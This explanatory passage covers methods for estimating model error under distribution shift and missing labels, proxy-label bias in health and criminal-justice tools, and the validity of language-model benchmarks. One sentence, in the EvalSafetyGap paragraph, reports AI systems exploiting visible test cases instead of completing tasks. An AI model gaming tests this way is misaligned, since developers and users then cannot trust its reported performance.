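Inverse-probability weighting lets each person with a known outcome stand in for similar people without one. Let $D_i$ be 1 if the outcome of person $i$ is known and 0 if not, and let $\pi(x)$ be the chance that a person with features $x$ has a known outcome. The estimate of the error in the test population is

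$$\hat{R}_{\text{test}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{D_i}{\pi(x_i)}\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

An old person's outcome has a one in ten chance of being known, so each old person with a known outcome gets a weight of ten. To estimate the error at the new site, the analyst multiplies this weight by the importance weight.

| | Young | Old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the test data | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
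| Known outcomes | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| Errors among them | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| Weight for missing outcomes | 2 | 10 | |
| Weight for the age mix | 0.5 | 3 | |
| Combined weight | 1 | 30 | |
| Weighted errors | 40 | 180 | 220 |

The 220 weighted errors per 1,000 people match the new site's true error rate of 22%. Correcting only for the missing outcomes gives 14%, which is right for the test population but not for the new site. Correcting only for the age mix, with weights of 0.5 and 3 on the 420 known cases, gives 14.6%.

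The estimate now depends heavily on 20 old people. One more error among them would add 30 weighted errors and raise the estimate by 3 percentage points. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%. The interval for the raw error is narrower, from 8% to 14%, but it doesn't contain the true error.

### Doubly robust estimation

An analyst can also avoid weights altogether. Morrison and colleagues describe fitting a second model, $\hat{h}(x)$, that predicts the AI model's loss for a person with features $x$, and averaging its predictions over the people at the new site. This works only if the loss model is right, just as weighting works only if the weights are right. Doubly robust estimation combines the two:

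$$\hat{R}_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{new}}\hat{h}(x_i)+\frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_{\substack{i\,\in\,\text{test}\\ \text{outcome known}}}\hat{w}(x_i)\big(\ell_i-\hat{h}(x_i)\big)$$

The first sum is the loss model's estimate for the new site. The second sum adds up the loss model's errors on cases with known outcomes, weighted to fit the new site.

Suppose the loss model wrongly predicts a 20% error rate for old people. Used alone, it would give an estimate of 16% for the new site (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20%). But it predicts four errors among the 20 old people with known outcomes, and there were six. The two extra errors each have a weight of 30, so they add 60 errors per 1,000, or 6 percentage points, and bring the estimate back to 22%. The table also shows what happens if the analyst wrongly gives old people a weight of 10.

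| | Weighting alone | Loss model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Loss model wrong | 22% | 16% | 22% |
| Weights wrong | 10% | 22% | 22% |
| Both wrong | 10% | 16% | 18% |

Simulations by Morrison and colleagues showed the same pattern. The uncorrected score was 12% too low in relative terms. The doubly robust estimate was unbiased when at least one of the two models was right, but every method was biased when both were wrong.

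They then applied the methods to a model that predicts lung cancer within six years. The test data came from a large US screening trial, whose participants were better educated and less ethnically diverse than the people eligible for screening nationally. The features of 189 eligible people came from a national health survey, which had no follow-up data on their outcomes. The doubly robust estimate of the Brier score was 0.049, substantially worse than the uncorrected score. Weighting alone gave 0.052, with a 12% larger standard error. As a check, the researchers split the trial's participants into two artificial populations, and the corrected estimates came close to the score computed from the real outcomes. But the split satisfied covariate shift by design, so it couldn't test whether the assumption holds for the national population.

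Correction can also change which model looks better. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, and want to know how likely a family is to be reported again if they don't. An investigation may itself prevent another report, so the records understate the risk for families who were investigated. The study compared a model trained on all the calls with one trained only on calls that staff hadn't investigated. The model trained on all calls scored better on the standard test, and the two did equally well on a test limited to uninvestigated calls. When the scores were corrected using doubly robust evaluation, the model trained only on uninvestigated calls did better.

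Nobody can observe what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so Coston and colleagues looked for indirect support. They checked how each model scored children whom social workers later placed outside the home. If staff investigated the highest-scoring half of calls, the same share as at the time, they would investigate 73% of these cases using the model that did better under doubly robust evaluation, and just over half using the other. This makes the reversal more believable, though placement is a different outcome from a repeat report and reflects social workers' own judgement.

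### A correction for both problems at once

Morrison and colleagues' method assumes that the test data include the outcome for every case, while Coston and colleagues' method assumes that the population stays the same. Often neither assumption holds for a hospital that buys a model. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) present what they believe is the first method to handle missing outcomes and a changed population together.

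The method estimates the target risk, $\psi=\mathbb{E}_T[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, which is the model's expected error in the deployment population. It works for any kind of model $f$ because it uses only the model's predictions. The evaluator needs records from the original population (the source), with outcomes for some people, and the features of people in the deployment population (the target). Under four assumptions, the evaluator can calculate the target risk from these data.

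| Assumption | Meaning | Can the data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on observables | Among source patients with the same recorded features, having a known outcome is unrelated to what the outcome is | No |
| Covariate shift | Patients with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in both populations | No |
| Positivity | Every kind of source patient has some minimum chance of a known outcome | Partly |
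| Bounded likelihood ratio | No kind of patient is more than a fixed number of times as common in the target as in the source | Partly, by comparing the features in both populations |

The estimator is

$$\hat{\psi}=\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[R_iD_i\,\frac{\hat{g}(X_i)}{\hat{\pi}(X_i)}\big(L_i-\hat{\mu}(X_i)\big)+(1-R_i)\,\hat{\mu}(X_i)\right]$$

Here $n_T$ is the number of target patients and $n$ is the total number of patients in both populations. $R_i$ is 1 for source patients and 0 for target patients, $D_i$ is 1 if the outcome is known, $L_i$ is the loss, and $\hat{\mu}$ predicts the loss from the features. $\hat{g}$ is the estimated chance that a patient with given features is in the target population, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the estimated chance that such a patient is in the source population and has a known outcome. In the example with two age groups and 1,000 people from each site,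 $\hat{g}/\hat{\pi}$ is 1 for the young and 30 for the old, as before.

Ulichney and Coston fit the three helper models ($\hat{\mu}$, $\hat{g}$ and $\hat{\pi}$) on one part of the data and apply them to another, a technique called double machine learning. The remaining bias depends on the product of the helper models' errors, so two errors of 10% leave a bias of roughly 1%. Analysts can therefore use flexible machine learning for the helper models and still get valid confidence intervals in large samples. This requires the helper models' errors to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which is easier to meet than the usual $n^{-1/2}$.

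#### The intensive-care experiments

Ulichney and Coston tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a model at a hospital with fairly typical patients and estimated its error at three others. One had younger patients and more African American patients, another had more white patients, and the third had older patients. The main experiment used real features and simulated outcomes, so the researchers knew the true error. They revealed about 30% of the outcomes and made the choice of which ones to reveal depend more and more on age.

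| Method | Corrects for | Result at the three other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Ulichney and Coston | Both problems | Least biased |
| Morrison and colleagues | Different population | Overestimated the error, increasingly so as missing outcomes depended more on age |
| Coston and colleagues | Missing outcomes | Biased, though about right when the hospital stayed the same |
| Weighting alone | Both problems | Substantially biased |

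The advantage was less clear when the researchers measured the typical size of the error, which includes random variation as well as bias. Morrison and colleagues' method did about as well at the hospital with younger patients, as did Coston and colleagues' method at the hospital with more white patients. At the hospital with older patients, the results were too uncertain to show which method was best.

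In another experiment, the outcomes were real as well. The model predicted four abnormal laboratory results, including low blood oxygen and high levels of BNP, a sign of strain on the heart. A patient's result was known only if a clinician had ordered the test. The new method estimated a significantly higher error than the uncorrected score did for BNP at two of the other hospitals and for low blood oxygen at one hospital. For troponin and creatine kinase, two signs of muscle damage, the estimates varied less between hospitals.

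Nobody knows which of these estimates is right, because the untested patients have no results. Clinicians order tests partly because of symptoms, but the features covered only demographics, details of the admission and the type of unit. If tested patients tend to be sicker than untested patients with the same recorded features, selection on observables fails, a risk that Ulichney and Coston acknowledge.

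#### What happens when the assumptions fail

Ulichney and Coston also broke each assumption in turn, using fully simulated data:

- **Selection on observables.** When a hidden variable affected both the outcomes and which of them were known, every method became biased. The new method and weighting alone did best while the violation was mild to moderate, but a large one spoiled all the estimates.
- **Covariate shift.** When people with the same features had different outcomes in the target population, every method became increasingly biased. The new method and weighting alone did better than the other two.
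- **Positivity.** When one kind of source patient had no known outcomes, the new method stayed unbiased.
- **Bounded likelihood ratio.** When more of the target patients were of a kind that was rare in the source, the new method had the least bias and the smallest typical error.

The method still worked when the two assumptions that an analyst can partly check failed, but not when the two that nobody can check from such data failed badly. In the age example, doctors might have recorded outcomes for those 20 old people because their cases were unusual. If the model were wrong about only 15% of the other 180, its error at the new site would be about 14%. The estimate would still be 22%, and an analyst could not detect the mistake from the data.

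### When faulty records look like a different population

Weighting can also make an estimate worse if the records have changed but the people haven't. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that predicts which users of a music-streaming service will let their subscriptions lapse. In one scenario, a larger share of users rarely used the service. In another, a simulated software fault set the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero. Both changes lowered average recorded activity, but the fault didn't make anyone more likely to leave.

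The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, and compared the estimate with the true value. Besides importance weighting, they tried optimal transport, which pairs each new record with a similar past one and assumes both have the same outcome.

| What changed | Error if the analyst assumes no change | Error with importance weighting | Error with optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
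| The users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting gave almost exact estimates when the users had changed. When the records were faulty, its estimates were worse than those made with no correction, because it treated active users whose activity was wrongly recorded as zero like past users who were inactive. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing each known fault in the past data, where outcomes are available, before correcting for the change in population. This generally improved the estimates, but it requires engineers to know which parts of their data system have failed.

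### Predicting accuracy from confidence or agreement

Other methods estimate accuracy from a model's predictions on new, unlabelled cases. Most classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. If the probabilities are well calibrated, a model with an average confidence of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so researchers first adjust the calculation until it gives the correct accuracy on labelled data from the original population.

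Two common methods use a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on new cases. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on familiar data. Difference of Confidences subtracts any drop in average confidence from that accuracy, so if average confidence drops from 88% on the familiar data to 78% on the new cases, the predicted accuracy is 70%. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) finds the confidence threshold that 80% of the familiar cases exceed. If only 65% of the new cases exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 65%.

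A single adjustment for all classes can hide errors in rare ones. A model trained mostly on healthy patients is often too confident when it answers "healthy" and not confident enough when it answers "ill", so an adjustment that gets the overall accuracy right can still be wrong for both classes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool that adjusts each class separately and combines several measures of confidence. It can also estimate sensitivity, precision and AUROC. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, MOVAL reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in segmentation, where a model outlines objects such as lesions. The researchers focused mainly on changes in how images are made, such as different scanner settings.

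A model's confidence scores come from the same model whose errors the analyst wants to find. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a model's biases grow under distribution shift and so weaken any estimate based on its outputs alone. It proposes combining the model's predictions with those of a large, general-purpose model and measuring how closely the original model agrees with the combination. This approach can overestimate accuracy if the models make the same mistakes, as can agreement-on-the-line, which compares models trained for the same task.

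### Where ODP-Bench found that these predictions fail

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Because many methods produce only a score, not an estimated accuracy, they checked whether each method ranked the models correctly. They called a method effective on a dataset if its rank correlation with true accuracy exceeded 0.7.

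| Shifted dataset | What changed | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and similar damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A rebuilt test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals that supplied tumour slides | 0.30 | -0.64 | 2 |
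| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Only women who were ill | 0.05 | -0.53 | 1 |

Most methods worked on artificially damaged small images, the most common test in earlier studies, but did much worse on many natural changes. Their failures were especially severe on CelebA, CheXpert and a dataset of birds, where the test covered only the group that models handle worst. On CheXpert, the results of five of the ten methods had a correlation below -0.5 with accuracy on ill women, so these methods tended to rank less accurate models higher.

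Yu and colleagues suspect that the cause is overconfidence due to shortcuts. In the CelebA training photographs, most of the blond people are women. Models learn to associate blond hair with women, then confidently classify blond men as not blond. A method that relies on confidence counts these errors as correct answers. To check whether small group size alone was the problem, the researchers applied five of the methods to single categories of another dataset, where no such shortcut existed. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79.

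The results for the hardest groups are imprecise, since the CelebA test had only 180 images and 30 models. The high correlations elsewhere may also make the methods look better than they are. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would have a perfect rank correlation and could still lead a hospital to accept a bad model. These methods are useful as a warning, because a sharp fall in confidence is a good reason to investigate, but steady confidence is weak evidence that a model is safe to use.

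### Using past labels to check new labellers

Past data can also improve an evaluation that uses new cases. Companies that build generative models often have experts judge a few outputs and less skilled workers or other AI models judge many. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier rounds in which both groups judged some of the same outputs to estimate how reliable each labeller is.

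With one labeller, the correction is simple algebra. Let $\alpha$ be the share of defective outputs that the labeller flags, $\beta$ the share of good outputs that the labeller passes, and $q$ the share of all outputs flagged in the new round. The true share of defects is then

$$\mu=\frac{q+\beta-1}{\alpha+\beta-1}$$

If past rounds show that a labeller flags 60% of defective outputs and passes 95% of good ones, and the labeller now flags 16% of outputs, the true share of defective outputs is (16% − 5%) / (60% − 5%), or 20%. HERO extends this idea to many labellers by finding the defect rate that makes all their judgements most likely. It can then reduce random error by using features available for both the past and new rounds, such as the wording of prompts. For example, HERO adjusts for a new sample that happens to contain more difficult prompts than usual.

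Ruan and colleagues tested HERO on a company's data about defects in computer-generated 3D objects, where experts put the defect rate at about 24%. A majority vote of the ordinary labellers gave an average estimate of 11%, and HERO gave 29%. HERO's estimates varied more from sample to sample, but its typical overall error was 8 percentage points, compared with 13 for the majority vote.

HERO requires the labellers in the new round to have taken part in earlier rounds and to be as reliable as before. It also assumes that, for a given true answer, one labeller's mistakes are unrelated to another's. If all the labellers overlook the same subtle defect, their agreement will look like strong evidence that the output is good. If one of the labellers is an AI model, an update could change its reliability, so the company would need new expert labels to measure it again. The adjustment for prompts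 requires a similar mix of prompts in both rounds. But HERO allows the model under test to make different errors from earlier versions, because the labellers judge its new outputs.

### When a small sample of new labels is worth more

A correction is most credible when the analyst knows why the populations differ and the records contain the relevant features. For example, a correction is reasonable when the new patients are older but are examined with the same scanner and diagnosed by the same rules. Covariate shift is often easier to defend for photographs than for tables of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) explains that people label images consistently, whereas tables often lack variables that affect the outcome, so the relation between the recorded features and the outcome changes from place to place. When outcomes are missing, a correction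 is easiest to trust if they were recorded according to a known rule or a lottery. It is much harder to trust if it relies on guessing why doctors or loan officers made their choices.

Labeling new cases avoids these assumptions if the buyer picks local cases at random and records all their outcomes correctly. It can also take far fewer cases. In the age example, the corrected estimate uses 420 known outcomes and has a standard error of about 6.2 points. A random sample of 45 people from the new site would be equally precise. Sometimes the recorded outcome is the wrong thing to measure, and neither weighting nor a larger sample can fix that.

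More test records would strengthen the case for the correction, but only if its assumptions hold. With 100,000 people in the test data instead of 1,000, the corrected estimate's standard error would fall to 0.6 points, and the buyer would need about 4,500 new labels to match it. But if the model is wrong about 35% of old people at the new site, not 30%, the true error is 25%, and the corrected estimate will be about 3 points too low however many records are used. An estimate from a random sample of about 210 local people would have a standard error of 3 points without this bias.

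Sometimes a buyer can't wait for new labels. The lung cancer model predicts diagnoses over six years, and lenders may not know for months or years whether borrowers will repay. A corrected estimate is then better than the raw score, especially if the analyst also reports how much it would change under plausible violations of the assumptions. In the age example, each extra point of error among old people at the new site adds 0.6 points to the overall error. A hospital that can accept an overall error of 28% can tolerate an error of up to 40% among the old, if the error among the young stays at 10%.

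When evaluators can collect some new labels, they can use the weights to see where those labels would help most. Finding the outcomes of 80 more randomly chosen old people in the original test data would cut the standard error from 6.2 points to 2.8, while doing the same for 80 more young people would barely change it.

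## The case that test labels and tasks measure the wrong thing

Reweighting old test cases and labelling a random sample of new ones both treat the recorded outcome as the right answer, but often it isn't. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may only have records of what each patient cost, and a court that wants to know who will commit another crime has records of arrests. Cost and arrest are proxy labels, meaning recorded quantities that stand in for the ones of interest. Even if the test cases are perfectly representative, a bad proxy label makes the score wrong, because the test measures how well the model predicts the proxy.

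The test estimates the model's expected error on the recorded outcome, but the buyer wants to know its expected error on the outcome of interest. If error means the share of wrong answers, these two errors differ by at most the share of cases where the outcomes disagree. Suppose a model matches 90% of the recorded outcomes, and 5% of those outcomes are wrong. Its true accuracy is then between 85% and 95%, depending on how often the model repeats the mistakes in the records.

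### Constructs and kinds of validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies measurement theory from the social sciences to this problem. Social scientists often study constructs, such as intelligence or teaching ability, that nobody can observe directly. They have to infer them from things they can observe, which always involves assumptions. Even measuring height involves some, such as whether shoes count, or whether sitting height matters more for a person who uses a wheelchair.

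Measurement errors don't always cancel out. If someone measures a person's height many times with a good ruler, the small errors average to nearly zero. The errors in heights on dating websites don't, because both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to AI models that grade other models' answers, links random errors to a lack of reliability and systematic errors to a lack of validity. Some US school districts rate teachers by changes in their students' test scores, and these ratings can be very unreliable. One New York teacher with over 26 years of experience got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

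Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The table explains four of them, using income as a measure of a person's social and economic position.

| Kind of validity | Question | Income as the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | It leaves out wealth and education, so a rich artist who earns little ranks too low |
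| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same concept? | It should roughly agree with an index that also counts wealth and education |
| Discriminant | Does it avoid tracking other concepts too closely? | Some correlation with gender is expected because of the pay gap, but a perfect one would be a warning |
| Predictive | Does it predict other things that go with the concept? | It should help to predict what people buy |

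The other three aspects are whether the results look plausible, whether they support known hypotheses about the concept, and what happens when people use them.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish predictive validity from what a held-out test checks. For a model that predicts patients' costs, a held-out test compares predicted costs with actual costs. To assess predictive validity, a researcher compares the predictions with something outside the model, such as the patients' health.

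### Health costs as a measure of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of a misleading proxy label. It examined a commercial algorithm that US hospitals use to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. The algorithm predicts a patient's total medical costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims, and does not use race as an input. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol others above the 55th percentile.

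The researchers had scores, costs and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. They compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

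To see how this affected who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm forecast costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate forecast of cost had to understate how ill they were. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other possible causes of the gap, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

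The researchers then trained three new models on two thirds of the data, each to predict a different label, and tested them on the remaining third. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The middle columns show the share of each outcome from the 3% of patients the model scored highest, so higher is better.

| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
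|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, but changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the label to a mix of predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

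Doctors had corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of patients who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each score band. Picking the patients in each band who were predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. Doctors can diagnose only the patients they see, so people with less access to care probably have more undiagnosed conditions. If so, the true gap in health was larger than 26%. It is also unclear whether the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. Hospitals assume that they do, and the study relied on this assumption without testing it.

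### Why ordinary validation missed the fault

A held-out test couldn't have revealed the problem, because it would also have used cost as the outcome. Separate results for each race would have looked reassuring, since the algorithm was well calibrated on cost for both. External validation at another hospital would have compared the predictions with that hospital's costs. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, and measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with health data.

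Researchers disagree about whether checking construct validity would have exposed the problem with using cost to measure health need. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check would have approved cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use, and that the failure was ethical because cost is not an adequate stand-in for need when access to care is unequal. Jacobs and Wallach, by contrast, find problems with three kinds of validity. Cost reflects access to care as well as health, which is a problem of content validity. Only 18% of the patients selected were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average, which raises doubts about discriminant validity. Patients with equal predicted costs did not have equal health, so predictive validity was poor.

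Jacobs and Wallach have the stronger case. Health care cost passes the check only if the evaluator has already replaced need for care with use of care, which is the mistake the check is meant to find. But Jacobs and Wallach applied their checks after Obermeyer and colleagues had published the mistake, so the example doesn't show that an evaluator would have thought to look for it.

### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

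Some US courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its developer defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Many crimes don't lead to an arrest, and police sometimes arrest innocent people. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools built on arrest data, and that the agreement would create a false sense of security because the tools share a flaw.

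With a biased label, extra information can make a model worse while its test score improves. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, study which inputs a model should have when its label is biased. Suppose 1,000 people return from prison to each of two neighbourhoods, and 300 in each commit another crime. Police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily and arrest 200 of its 300 offenders, but only 100 in the other. A model that gives everyone the same risk has an AUROC of 0.50. If the developer adds neighbourhood as an input, the AUROC rises to 0.60 for predicting arrest but stays at 0.50 for predicting crime. The new model scores better on arrest records, but it rates people from the heavily patrolled neighbourhood as twice as risky as people from the other, who are just as likely to commit another crime.

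Developers could use a narrower label, such as arrest for a violent crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes these arrests as more meaningful than the plentiful arrests for any offence, but so rare that there may be too few to train a model well. A developer who looks only at the width of the confidence interval will choose arrest for any offence as the label.

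### A review of 445 language-model benchmarks

Benchmarks for language models raise a similar problem, except that the task itself may be the proxy. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It gives models short school-level word problems and checks whether the final answer exactly matches the recorded one. Even if every recorded answer is correct, the benchmark can still be a poor measure of reasoning.

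Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers justify their benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining articles and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts answered questions about how researchers had defined each benchmark's concept, chosen its tasks, scored the answers and supported their claims.

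| Practice | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defines the concept | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Reuses data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compares results with other benchmarks of similar concepts | 35.2% |
| Compares models with humans | 32.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses error margins or statistical tests | 16.0% |
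| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, so about 59% of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. In 12.3% of articles, the benchmark relied entirely on data that were easy to obtain, and in a further 27.0% it did so in part. Convenient data can distort a test in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, the American mathematics exam AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark that reuses those questions doesn't test how a model handles large, awkward numbers.

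Benchmarks can also measure more than their builders intend. About a fifth required answers in a structured format, which some models have trouble producing. A model that reasons correctly but breaks the formatting rules will get a low score for reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend testing skills such as formatting separately. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but see less support for using it to measure general logical reasoning. Models also did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because GSM8K's questions had leaked into training data.

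The review measures what researchers reported about their benchmarks, not whether the benchmarks work. An article may omit the defence of a good test. Two experts reading the same article agreed moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) goes too far in citing the review to support the view that many benchmarks are largely useless, because showing that a benchmark fails requires data on how models perform on it.

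### Do benchmarks for the same concept agree?

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides such data. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks under 11 concepts, using each benchmark's description in the paper that introduced it. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended too much on formatting, then analysed the remaining 48.

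Two benchmarks should rank models similarly if they measure the same concept (convergence) and agree less if they measure different ones (discrimination). Many safety benchmarks did badly on convergence. They were grouped by whether they measured bias, refusal of harmful requests or detection of unsafe content, and within each group the correlations between rankings varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. Capability benchmarks did badly on discrimination, since a reasoning benchmark often agreed with a knowledge benchmark as closely as with another reasoning benchmark.

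The researchers checked this result using individual questions. Like Recht and colleagues' explanation of the ImageNet scores, their method assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one version that gives each model a single ability and another that gives it a separate ability for each benchmark. They then tested both versions on a held-back fifth of the answers. If separate abilities predict these answers much better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

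| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUROC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two of knowledge | 0.002 |
| One of reasoning, one of knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two of reasoning | 0.016 |
| Two of the same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One of refusal, one of over-refusal | 0.062 |

Two reasoning benchmarks differed from each other slightly more than a reasoning benchmark did from a knowledge benchmark. Tests of refusal and over-refusal (rejecting harmless requests) differed clearly, as their designers intended. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

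In a set of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, whether two benchmarks shared a scoring format predicted how similarly they ranked AI models about twice as strongly as whether they tested the same concept. The effect of scoring format was strongest for benchmarks in which another language model grades the answers.

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, can measure reasoning ability instead. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, so a better score may only show that the model reasons better.

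Correlations like these are easier to interpret for one suspicious benchmark than for a whole concept. Children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, so ranking pupils aged 5 to 15 by either would give a similar order, even though the two are different things. Similarly, the 53 models ranged from very small to very large, and size may improve both reasoning and knowledge. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't remove the effect of general ability. The high correlations don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same, but they make a high score on a reasoning benchmark weak evidence of reasoning in particular.

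### The reply that every measure is a proxy

Defenders of imperfect labels can point out that every measure rests on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach agree, using height as an example, and they treat validity as a matter of degree. But whether a particular measure is acceptable depends on how large its errors are and whom they affect. Chronic conditions and costs, for example, are both proxies for a patient's needs, yet they led to very different groups of patients getting help.

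### When a flawed label still ranks models correctly

A proxy label may give the wrong score and still identify the better model. This is certain in one simple case. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, and the records get each case wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the case or the model's answer. A model with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\varepsilon)+(1-a)\,\varepsilon=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,a$$

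If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model with 90% accuracy scores 82% and one with 80% accuracy scores 74%. The order can't change as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. This may help explain why ImageNot's many wrong labels did not change its ranking of models.

Systematic errors are different because a model can learn them and score higher by repeating them. In the health study, the model trained on total costs was the best of the three at finding costly patients and the worst at finding patients with chronic conditions. Each model did best on the label it was trained to predict. With the Pennsylvania bail records, models trained on unreliable outcomes also scored highest when tested on those outcomes.

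A ranking can also become unreliable once developers aim to score well on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety, describes how choosing or training models by a proxy can expose a mismatch between the proxy and the real goal. It cites reports of AI systems that exploited visible test cases instead of completing the task. Passing those tests may have been a fair sign of good code before developers started to reward it.

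### Concepts without an agreed standard

A new thermometer can be checked against a trusted one, but there is no trusted test of reasoning. Desai and colleagues note that researchers have validated few benchmarks, if any, this way. When two safety benchmarks disagree, one may be faulty, or they may reflect different but reasonable ideas of safety. Low agreement among the parts of a single test isn't always a defect either. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, combines five signs that need not rise and fall together.

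The usual answer is to define the concept for a particular purpose before building the test. Branford and Kraft use mathematical ability as an example. A software engineer may want to know whether a model's calculations are accurate enough for an application, while a cognitive scientist may want to know whether it solves problems the way people do. One test is unlikely to serve both, but each can check a test against their own definition. A buyer rarely needs to define reasoning in general. For example, a company that wants a model to check invoices can define success as finding the errors its accountants would find.

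### How to tell a tolerable proxy from a misleading one

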